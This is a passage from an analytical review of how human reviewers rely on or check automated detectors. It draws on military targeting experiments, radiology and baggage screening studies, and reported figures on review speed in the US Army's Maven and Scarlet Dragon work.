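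The detector alone had a d′ of 2.78, so the weaker observers would have done slightly better by copying its red boxes than by combining them with their own judgement. By that standard they relied on the detector too little, although they needed its help most. Some of this gap may result from how Deza and colleagues formed the groups, since people who happened to have a bad session were more likely to be classed as weaker. The stronger observers did better with the boxes than the detector did alone, which fits the theoretical point that a machine's help is most valuable to a person who is also good at the task.

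The weaker observers also used the boxes to work faster. With the detector on, they spent about 9 seconds on each image, while the stronger observers spent about 14.

Deza and colleagues used an eye tracker to separate two ways of missing an armed person: search errors, in which the observer never looks at the person, and recognition errors, in which the observer looks straight at the person but takes them for unarmed. With the boxes on, observers typically reached an armed person by the third place they looked, but the share of armed people they never looked at did not fall significantly. Recognition errors fell a little among the weaker observers, just short of statistical significance. The boxes seem to have helped people reach some targets sooner without making their search more complete.

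### Expert analysts and the reliability of the marks

Kahn and colleagues overlook earlier work with professional users of automated target marks when they call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007) reports a test of 12 expert image analysts of the Israeli Air Force. The analysts examined radar images, which look quite unlike photographs and are difficult to read. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets, and the analysts clicked on those they believed to be targets.

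In half of the blocks, red rectangles marked some of the objects. The rectangles simulated a recognition system with a precision of 80, 50 or 33 percent, and Setter and colleagues told the analysts which figure applied. Each block with rectangles had a matching block of mirror images without them:

| Precision of the marks | Targets found, without and with marks | Other objects wrongly accepted, without and with marks |
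|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% and 71% | 18% and 27% |
| 50% | 69% and 69% | 24% and 23% |
| 33% | 66% and 52% | 26% and 21% |

With a good aid, the experts found more targets but also accepted more objects that were not targets. With a poor aid, both numbers fell. The aid therefore changed how readily the experts called an object a target (their criterion), but had little effect on how well they could tell targets from other objects (their sensitivity, or d′). The published differences in d′ are small, between 0.06 and 0.25, and did not vary significantly with the aid's precision. Their direction is unclear because their signs are inconsistent with the columns they summarise.

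The bottom row is the most troubling for target review because an aid that was wrong two times in three led experts to miss targets they would probably have found without it. They found 52 percent of the targets, against 66 percent in the matching images without marks. An analyst who could ignore a bad aid would have done as well as without it. The detector in the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles had a precision of 15 percent, lower than that of any aid Setter and colleagues tested.

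Setter and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that if the system gave each object its own confidence level, analysts would become more lenient mainly about objects likely to be targets, and would find more targets without accepting more false ones. This is plausible if the confidence scores are calibrated, but Setter and colleagues did not test it. They also did not report results separately for marked and unmarked objects, so it is unclear whether the extra wrong acceptances with the best aid were objects the aid had wrongly marked or came from analysts becoming less strict about everything in the image. With 12 analysts and 12 images in each block, a separate breakdown would have been unreliable anyway.

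### Soldiers in simulated combat

An infantry soldier has less time than an image analyst and may be shooting at a person. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017) reports an experiment in which 28 soldiers in an immersive virtual environment looked for human targets and identified them as friendly or hostile. They worked by day and by night, with and without software that pointed out people.

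The software marked people without classifying them as hostile or friendly. But in some conditions it was more likely to detect enemies than friends, or the reverse, so a mark was itself evidence of which side a person was on. For example, if a detector marks 80 percent of enemies but only 40 percent of friends (invented figures), a mark doubles the odds that the person is an enemy. Something similar could happen with a vehicle detector if its developers had many more training images of an opponent's vehicles than of civilian ones.

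The software's marks helped the soldiers find people, especially at night. The soldiers also told friends from enemies more accurately among the people the software had marked than among those it had missed. They adjusted their criterion in the direction of the software's bias, but by less than the bias warranted, which is the "sluggish beta" that Meyer and Kuchar describe. Reiner and colleagues recommend telling users about any known bias. Analysts can't correct for a bias nobody has measured, and they may correct too little even when they have been told about one.

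Some combat identification systems rely on a reply from the target. A device on the soldier's weapon sends out a signal, and a transponder worn by a friendly soldier returns one. If there is no reply, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes an experiment with such a system on the M16A2 rifle, working at 100 or 60 percent reliability, under different levels of visibility. The system's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets the participants engaged, and the size of this effect depended on visibility. Reliability had no significant effect on how many threats they missed.

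If that holds more widely, a force that tracks only how many enemies its troops hit might not notice its identification software getting worse. But the statistics suggest there were about 12 participants, so the lack of an effect on missed threats is weak evidence that there is none.

### When the cue is wrong and the light is poor

The strongest sign of over-reliance comes from *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025), in which 17 volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets showing the view from a drone flying over countryside. As each object appeared, it was marked in red if the AI classified it as a target and in blue if not. The volunteers, who knew that the AI was not perfect, had 2.5 seconds to decide for themselves whether the object was a target.

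Baker and colleagues made half of the blocks harder by simulating poor light. In that light, the average participant was right in about 84 percent of all trials but in only 43.5 percent of those where the marker was the wrong colour, which is worse than guessing. The published averages imply that the colour was wrong in about 15 percent of trials, so participants would have done about as well overall by copying the marker without looking at the object. Every trial had a coloured marker, so the experiment did not measure how well the same people would have done without one.

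Adding more people did not solve the problem. Baker and colleagues simulated teams by taking the majority vote of individual answers. A team of eight was right 99 percent of the time when the marker was correct and 42.6 percent when it was wrong. Voting cancels out errors that people make independently, but here they had all seen the same wrong colour. The participants' confidence was little help either. When the colour was wrong, even answers given with very high confidence were right only about 58 percent of the time.

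Baker and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in the brain, mainly to test a remedy based on those signals. They found that an early visual response differed between targets and other objects even when participants gave the wrong answer. They conclude that the participants' visual system had picked up the difference and that the marker affected a later stage of the decision. This conclusion is tentative because the study had 17 participants, but it would help explain why telling people to look harder might not be enough.

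### What military people say about AI

Surveys are easier to run than experiments, and several have asked cadets and officers how they feel about AI. In 2024, Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow surveyed US cadets about future war. In 2025, Lushenko published a conjoint experiment conducted in the US military. In this type of survey, respondents evaluate imaginary cases that differ in several features at once. According to Kahn and colleagues, this research shows that some military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

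The West Point cadets gave similarly mixed answers. They were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and beneficial, but also more likely to consider it dangerous. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by 7 percentage points, while the public agreed by a margin of 27 points.

Such answers poorly predict how the same people use an automated aid. The cadets and the public scored almost the same on a combined index of trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Within each group, attitudes to AI also did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Stated trust mattered somewhat more in the nine-country study, where people with above-median trust responded more strongly than others to being told that an algorithm had been extensively tested. But this result again covers how often people switched,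 not how often they were wrong to switch.

One reason for the gap is that officers answer a questionnaire about AI in general, while an analyst has to judge one detection from one piece of software. A person can sincerely believe that people must check everything an AI does and still accept a detection because the image is blurred and there are more to review. Officers also know which answer their profession approves of. A survey in which nearly all of them insist on human oversight is therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly they would carry it out.

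### Who relies too much, and when

People followed wrong advice from the machine at rates ranging from 8 percent among the cadets to more than half among the volunteers in the drone simulation. Military training may explain some of this difference, but the tasks also differed. Participants at West Point had at least 7 seconds to answer before they saw any advice. In the drone simulation, the colour appeared with the object, the whole decision took at most 2.5 seconds, and the colour was usually correct. Like the drone volunteers, reviewers on a system such as Maven see the machine's answer, a box and class name, as soon as the image appears. No experiment described here changed only when the advice appeared, so it is unknown how much of the difference this timing explains.

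People seem most likely to over-rely on a machine when they can't easily check its answer and have seen it get most things right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research on automation bias, most of it outside the armed forces, in which people made more errors of over-reliance with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This would make a very good detector's errors harder to catch than a mediocre one's.

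Relying too little on the aid is also common, though less visible. Examples are the weaker searchers who performed slightly worse than the detector they were using, and the soldiers who adjusted too little for a biased detector.

Targets were also much more common in these experiments than they are likely to be in real drone or satellite imagery. In the virtual drone flights, 20 of every 50 objects were targets, and in the search for armed people, more than 60% of the scenes contained at least one. In real imagery, launchers may make up one in a hundred vehicles or one in a thousand, and an analyst may see none in a whole shift.

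## Evidence from radiology, baggage screening and other image review

Radiologists and baggage screeners work under conditions the military experiments left out. Their sessions are long, most of their images contain nothing dangerous, and a missed tumour or bomb can kill someone. Biopsies and later illness reveal many of a radiologist's mistakes, so researchers can count errors in ordinary work.

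### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported this "low-prevalence effect" in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using an artificial baggage-screening task. Their volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

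*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of searches for rare and more common targets, from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion), but their ability to tell targets from other objects (d′) did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The average shift in criterion was very large (about 1.8 standard deviations), but this is probably an overestimate because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. People may also search less thoroughly, since *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare.

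Radiologists also seem to miss more cancers when cancer is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Even then, only about 1 percent of the cases they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, 7 were found by all six. The radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, but people may also look harder when they know they are being tested.

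These results apply fairly directly to an analyst who searches raw video for launchers. In label review, the relevant figure is the share of boxes that contain real targets, which is usually higher than the share of real targets among all vehicles. In the earlier example, launchers were 1 percent of the vehicles but 15 percent of the boxes, so the detector should weaken the effect. The effect would probably be strong over farmland, where only 2 percent of the boxes contained real targets.

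Analysts can wrongly confirm false detections when most of the boxes they review are real targets. Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* notes that searches for common objects produce many more false positives than searches for rare ones. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may change their criterion without noticing when software sends them a list with more cancers than usual. An analyst who has spent a month confirming tanks at a depot may therefore be too lenient on the first day of reviewing images of farmland.

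Evans and colleagues call this strictness probably adaptive in most situations, which fits the theory. They worry about it in screening because a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary further test. In target review, an analyst who wrongly accepts a box may get a farmer killed, so some of the same strictness could protect civilians.

### Reviewers who never learn the truth

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards strictness in experiments where people learned after each image whether they had been right. Most analysts don't get such feedback, so they may show a weaker low-prevalence effect than laboratory volunteers, or they may become more lenient. When people sort objects one at a time without feedback and one category becomes rarer, they can start to include more doubtful cases in it. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. In search tasks, however,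 withholding feedback usually removed the shift towards strictness without reversing it.

Label review looks more like sorting than searching, because the detector has already found the object. An analyst who has seen no launcher all week might become readier to accept an irrigation pipe as one. This is an extrapolation from laboratory tasks, but such a shift would be more dangerous than analysts becoming stricter. *Great expectations* found that, without feedback, small differences in the initial instructions had a large effect on how people searched, so an officer who tells analysts to expect many launchers could influence what they find.

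### Long watches

Attention declines as people keep watch. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer step round a dial for two hours and report when it occasionally took a double step. After about half an hour, they missed noticeably more of the double steps.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that signals in vigilance experiments like Mackworth's are brief, while a screening image stays on display until the expert moves on, so a tired radiologist can look again. Watching live drone video is more like watching Mackworth's dial, so a detector that marks vehicles and keeps the frame should spare analysts the work that fatigue harms most. How carefully they will check the detector's boxes in the eighth hour is less certain. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* also found that people missed more of the rarer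 targets, but its sessions lasted only 7 to 15 minutes.

Workloads also differ. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany's screening programme interpret hundreds of images a week. At two minutes per box, an analyst would check 240 in an eight-hour shift.

### Wrong suggestions and experience

Experience protects radiologists from wrong advice, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

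| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without suggestions, so part of each gap may come from the help of correct suggestions. Sánchez also notes that real clinical systems are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the ratings. The objection about error rates applies less to targeting, where a detector may well be wrong more often than that.

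A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 percent without the AI to 23 percent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 percent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent for very experienced ones. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, which is too few to conclude that experts are unaffected by the AI's errors. But both experiments suggest that a force takes a greater risk if it gives label review to its newest analysts.

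Radiologists can also miss abnormalities because the software leaves them unmarked. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Readers found a median of 71 percent of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked without prompts, but only 39 percent when they worked with them. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so the study can't show how often this happens in practice. It does suggest that readers are less suspicious of an area the AI leaves unmarked than of the same area viewed without AI. An analyst could likewise overlook a vehicle because the software hasn't drawn a box around it.

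Software can also make people more confident without making them look at the image again. In a study of trainee radiologists, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, participants gave mixed reasons for changing a rating after seeing the AI's output, including that it had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. If a military analyst became more confident for the same reason, someone reading the targeting file could mistake that confidence for additional evidence.

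### Trials in which AI helped

The strongest evidence for AI support comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

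*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) contains the final results. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarises.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
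| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise their number by more than 20 percent, and it did. The 12 percent fall could be due to chance. Radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. Since they found more cancers without more false alarms, the procedure became better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without it, whereas the aid in the Israeli radar experiment mainly made analysts stricter or more lenient.

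*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomised studies in which AI support raised cancer detection by 17 and 18 percent. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results, and the AI acted as a third reader. If the AI's score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than conventional reading.

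Colonoscopy may be a closer match for drone work because the doctor watches moving video. In a 685-patient trial that Sánchez describes, software marked suspicious spots during the examination. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 percent of patients, up from 40.4 percent. The doctor could turn the camera back for another look, which an analyst who doesn't control the drone may not be able to do.

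### What the screening workflow had

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every examination, including those with the lowest scores, whereas label review may cover only what the detector has flagged. This difference matters because software may overlook the same things as people. In the study of different software versions, the newer one gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5 percent of the interval cancers. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, but the gap gives some support to the theoretical concern that detector and reviewer fail on the same cases.

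A suspicious mammogram also leads to further examinations before anyone treats the woman, which makes a high share of false alarms tolerable. In an interim analysis of 80,033 women, MASAI's radiologists recalled 22 of every 1,000 women in the AI group, and about 6 of those 22 had cancer. More than seven in ten recalls were therefore false alarms, about the same share as among the labels accepted by the weaker reviewer in the earlier example. That share would be tolerable in targeting only if an accepted label likewise led to a new attempt to identify the object. If the next officer simply worked from the label, it would be disastrous for so many to be wrong.

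The Swedish researchers learned from follow-up what both groups had missed. Without follow-up, even very poor software can stay in use. Sánchez gives the example of a model meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before any independent evaluation. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the cases and that 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not see the overall pattern, and a reviewer who goes through boxes one at a time cannot see it either.

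In medical screening, unlike target review, no one is trying to evade detection. Tumours vary in appearance, but not in response to the software radiologists use. Baggage screening is more like target review in this respect, because some people hide things on purpose.

### Better than the person, or better than both?

Kong and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues as finding that, across many tasks and systems, people working with AI perform worse on average. The meta-analysis compared each pair of person and AI with whichever of the two did better alone, while the MASAI researchers compared screening with AI to screening without it. This finding is compatible with the Swedish results because a person can do better with AI than alone but still do worse than the AI alone, as the weaker searchers did in the experiment with armed people.

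A force needs the two comparisons for different purposes. To decide whether to give analysts a detector, it has to compare their performance with and without one. To find out whether their review removes enough of the detector's errors, it has to compare the labels they accept with the detector's raw output. An average over many tasks can't settle either question for missile launchers, but it is a good reason not to assume that adding a person to an accurate detector will improve the result.

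### Flagging much or flagging little

A detector's confidence threshold also affects the people who review its output. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) studied 78 professional annotators who drew boxes around faces in video so that software could blur them. Recall mattered most because one missed face can reveal a person's identity. Each annotator worked on 24 clips of 30 seconds. A third of the annotators had no AI, a third corrected boxes from a "restrained" AI that kept only face detections with a score of at least 0.8, and a third corrected boxes from a "zealous" AI that kept detections with scores as low as 0.01 but discarded very short tracks.

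Annotators took an average of 63 minutes per clip without AI, 55 with the restrained AI and 44 with the zealous one. Those using the zealous AI also had higher recall than those using the restrained one. Both groups had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 97 percent, higher than people without AI (94.5 percent) or either AI alone (91 to 93 percent).

The zealous AI saved time because annotators could delete a false box from a whole clip with two clicks, while adding a missing face could mean adjusting a box in frame after frame. Rejecting a detection in Maven also takes very few clicks. But most people can see at once whether a box contains a face, blurring a lamppost by mistake harms nobody, and most of the zealous AI's boxes were correct. A launcher detector with a threshold of 0.01 could overwhelm its reviewers with false boxes, each of which might lead to a strike.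 The result supports using a low threshold to find things to investigate further, but not to propose targets to a hurried approver.

In a pilot study, Xu and colleagues marked boxes as "Certain" or "Uncertain" to help annotators, but dropped the labels after the annotators found them confusing. This is limited evidence that reviewers may not make good use of confidence scores just because the screen displays them.

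### After the software is switched off

All three groups then annotated 12 more clips without AI. Those who had worked with the restrained AI were now slower than both other groups and had lower recall than those who had worked with the zealous AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that the restrained AI's users had come to accept its incomplete boxes as the standard. The two AIs also used different software to follow faces from frame to frame, so the threshold may not be the only cause.

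Doctors who routinely use AI may become less skilled at searching without it. In four Polish centres, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies without AI in the three months before it came into routine use. In the next three months, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they still did without it. Sánchez, who describes the study, cautions that a change in the patients could also explain the drop. If the effect is real, analysts who have spent months confirming a detector's boxes may also search less well than they used to, which matters for any force that plans to fall back on human search when the detector fails in new terrain.

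### The effort of checking

The difficulty of checking the software's output may explain much of the difference between the good and bad results. In their 2017 review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found over-reliance even among people with only one task, typically when the advice was hard to verify. Sánchez similarly argues that software that marks a spot in a colonoscopy video gives the doctor something easy to inspect, while checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently, so people are more tempted to accept it. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis because the studies did not vary the effort of checking while keeping everything else the same.

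Labels on satellite images vary in how long they take to check. An analyst can check the label on an airliner on a runway at a glance, but may need an hour to decide whether to reject the label on a truck in a farmyard, even though rejecting it takes only a click or two.

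## Tests and observations of review in military units

Most public information about how military staff review detections comes from one formation, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which refined Maven for targeting in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Its officers have said a lot about speed and staffing, but they have given reporters only a few percentages on errors and have explained little about how they measured them.

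### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The corps started the series in late 2020 and had run at least 10 exercises when Army Times published *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. According to Probasco, participants practise every step from finding possible targets and filtering out the unlawful ones to firing. They begin with simple simulations and end with live rounds against practice targets. C4ISRNET's *Army's Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021) describes an October 2021 exercise in which they scanned 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia and dropped two bombs on a range.

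That month Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI-enabled targeting, gave the results of a recent test. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the AI alone reached a precision of 44 percent and people alone about 85 percent. When the AI showed people where to look, they exceeded 95 percent, and the job took about an hour instead of more than 320 minutes.

Taken at face value, this is the best public result for review in any military unit, because people and the detector did better together than either did alone. But "precision" is the magazine's word, and O'Callaghan spoke more loosely of the ability to identify what to look for. The two possible readings have very different implications.

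If all three figures are precision in the strict sense, 44 of every 100 boxes are real targets and 56 are false. To reach 95 percent, analysts must accept real targets at about 24 times the rate they accept false boxes. The sharp reviewer in the earlier example managed a factor of 9, which would have produced 88 percent here. Either the corps's analysts were exceptionally good, or the detector's false boxes were easy to reject. The 95 percent figure also doesn't show how many real targets the analysts rejected. It would be about the same whether they accepted 42 real targets and 2 false boxes or 20 real targets and 1 false box.

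If the figures are recall, people who only judged the detector's boxes could have found no more than 44 percent of the targets, so to reach 95 percent they must have searched much of the imagery themselves. That is hard to reconcile with O'Callaghan's statement that an analyst no longer looks at 700 square kilometres but is "rapidly checking what the computer has provided". The first reading therefore seems more likely, and on that reading the number of targets the detector missed is unknown. The magazine's account also does not include the number of objects or analysts, and O'Callaghan was describing a system he was responsible for making work.

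### Sixty percent against 84

In 2024, Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the corps's human analysts. These figures have been cited more widely than the earlier ones, but later accounts disagree about the conditions they apply to. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* says that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate drops elsewhere. The Brennan Center says the algorithms could identify a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. Military Times gives a rate below 30 percent for "adverse conditions", such as bad weather or poor visibility.

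These versions are more consistent than they first appear. None of them says that the detector failed in the desert. Much of its training data came from the desert, so one would expect it to do badly in snow. Manson gives a similar account of early 2022 in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), saying that the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and that the companies retrained them overnight using images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv.

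The meaning of the 60 percent figure is less clear. In the tank version, it seems to be either recall or the share of detected tanks that the detector identified correctly. Neither measures how often the detector called something else a tank.

A drop from 60 to 30 percent could also be hard for a reviewer to see. In the earlier example of a region with 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers, a detector with 60 percent recall that wrongly flags 5 percent of the other vehicles produces 555 boxes. If snow halves its recall and changes nothing else, it produces 525. The analysts' queue is almost as long, but the detector now misses 70 launchers instead of 40, and the precision of the labels that the sharp reviewer accepts falls from 52 to 35 percent.

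The 84 percent apparently describes people identifying objects for themselves, not reviewers catching a detector's mistakes. It is very close to O'Callaghan's 85 percent for people alone in 2021. The earlier AI figure of 44 percent and the later one of 60 percent may well measure different things, so they don't establish that the AI improved while people stayed the same.

An experimental US Air Force system did worse than either in 2021, when it was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, according to Military Times. A score of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1 that the label is correct, but the real odds were 1 to 3. If the sharp reviewer checked those detections, 75 percent of the accepted labels would be correct. If that reviewer also trusted the score,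 they would believe that nearly 99 percent were correct.

Newer claims come without numbers. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists among Maven's successes an improvement in accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". This may be true for some classes and some terrain, but analysts can't use the claim unless the agency says which. St Clair (2025), in *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*, describes a December 2025 round of Scarlet Dragon that also tested drones and defences against them, with Maven sharing the targeting data. In August 2026 the corps was testing counter-drone sensors for another round, according to the U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners*.

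The Air Force has also run a series of human-machine trials. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that officials were enthusiastic, but that the algorithms still proposed bad or nonsensical options, which people had to catch. Those trials concern decisions about what to do, so they can't supply the missing evidence on image review.

### How fast people approve targets

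The best-known figure on speed also comes from Manson's 2024 Bloomberg report, in which a targeting officer said he could sign off up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) adds that the officer in Manson's book who kept clicking "accept", probably the same man, was sceptical at first and had little insight into why the machine had flagged each item.

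Probasco adds two figures for whole units. The corps's cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders also hope that units can eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour. Converted into time per decision, the rates are:

| Rate | People assumed to be reviewing | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 an hour, without Maven | 1 | 2 minutes |
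| 80 an hour, with Maven | 1 | 45 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour | 20 | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour | 5 | 18 seconds |

The last two rows are illustrations. Probasco doesn't say that a cell of 20 would make all 1,000 decisions, and some of its members would presumably be assigning weapons or talking to aircraft. The aim is 1,000 decisions an hour, not 1,000 strikes, and it covers both "choosing and dismissing" targets, so a unit that dismissed 900 of 1,000 candidates would meet it.

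Forty-five seconds is a long time by laboratory standards. The West Point cadets had 10 seconds or less to identify an aircraft, and the observers who searched scenes for armed people spent 9 to 14 seconds on each. An analyst can certainly confirm a tank in the open in 45 seconds. But the officer was approving targets, which also involves establishing whose vehicle it is and who is nearby, and nobody can work that out from scratch in that time. His pace is defensible if others had already done that work and he was checking that the file was complete, but alarming if he was the first person to look closely at the object. The published accounts don't show which was the case.

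The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is similarly incomplete. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then the NGA's director, went further than Probasco and said the small team could "match and even exceed" the old cell (Breaking Defense, 2025). Neither account includes the share of targets that each cell identified correctly.

### Strike counts and review time

Critics often estimate review time from the number of strikes. In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, according to CSIS. *90 Second War*, an article on the Australian Army website The Cove, counts about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours and puts the maximum time for human review at "under 48 seconds per target".

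The figure of 48 seconds per target comes from dividing twelve hours by 900, and it assumes that one person reviewed all the targets in sequence and that nobody had examined any of them before the first bomb fell. A hundred reviewers working in parallel would have had 80 minutes per target.

Review of targets in the Iran war probably began before the bombing, because bases and headquarters stay where they are for years and staffs can prepare files on them long before a war. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* includes a statement by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, that in 2003 some 50 to 100 people planned about 1,000 targets over six months, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that person would have had five minutes per target. In 2003, 50 people working 60-hour weeks would have spent about 78 hours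 of work on each. Sankar sells the software and was speaking loosely, so the figures deserve little weight. Still, he described two weeks of work, and a count of one day's strikes doesn't measure that time.

A target file prepared early may not have been checked carefully, and it can go out of date. Some targets also can't have been prepared in advance. Manson told Bateman that many would be on the move or not chosen beforehand, and reviewers may have had very little time for those. How many of the 1,000 targets were prepared in advance is not public.

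The number of targets the software can process is also a poor measure of review. GZERO Media, citing Manson, says that Maven could handle around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The Decoder quotes Admiral Pierre Vandier of NATO saying that the number of targets AI can nominate is "just skyrocketing". This growth puts pressure on reviewers, because if nominations grow fivefold and the number of reviewers stays the same, each nomination gets a fifth of the attention, or most get none.

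### Where the saved time goes

Maven's defenders answer that the right measure is the share of time spent on judgement, not the total time per target, and that this share was very small before Maven. They can cite Cukor's estimate that analysis took up only 3 percent of his people's time.

The argument is coherent. Suppose that share held for the officer who signed off 30 targets an hour. Of his two minutes per target, fewer than four seconds would have gone into judgement. If Maven then let him spend half of his 45 seconds on judgement, he would have more than 22 seconds, six times as much as before, even though he was working at more than twice the pace. (Cukor was talking about intelligence work in general, so this only shows that a faster officer could be a more careful one.)

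The public record suggests, however, that the corps used much of the time and labor it saved for things other than closer review. The officer approved 80 targets an hour instead of considering 30 for nearly two minutes each. The exercise cell did the work of 2,000 people with 20, and O'Callaghan's test finished in an hour. According to Probasco, General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and championed the project, judged the project's progress by the efficiency of targeting. That is a sensible way to hold software developers accountable, but it rewards a cell for approving targets quickly and does not by itself reward an analyst for taking a second look.

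*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. The steps before that decision have changed, according to Manson. She says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that Maven's developers counted six points in a decision cycle at which a person was involved. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, and she doesn't say which points they were. Removing the person probably prevents errors at any points where a clerk only copied coordinates, but it takes away an independent check on the evidence at any points where somebody looked at it afresh.

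### Users who noticed the errors

The soldiers Probasco describes noticed that a detector got worse as the weather changed. This is the clearest public example of users catching a fault in the detector as a whole. They seem to have seen a pattern across many detections, which is harder than rejecting a single bad one.

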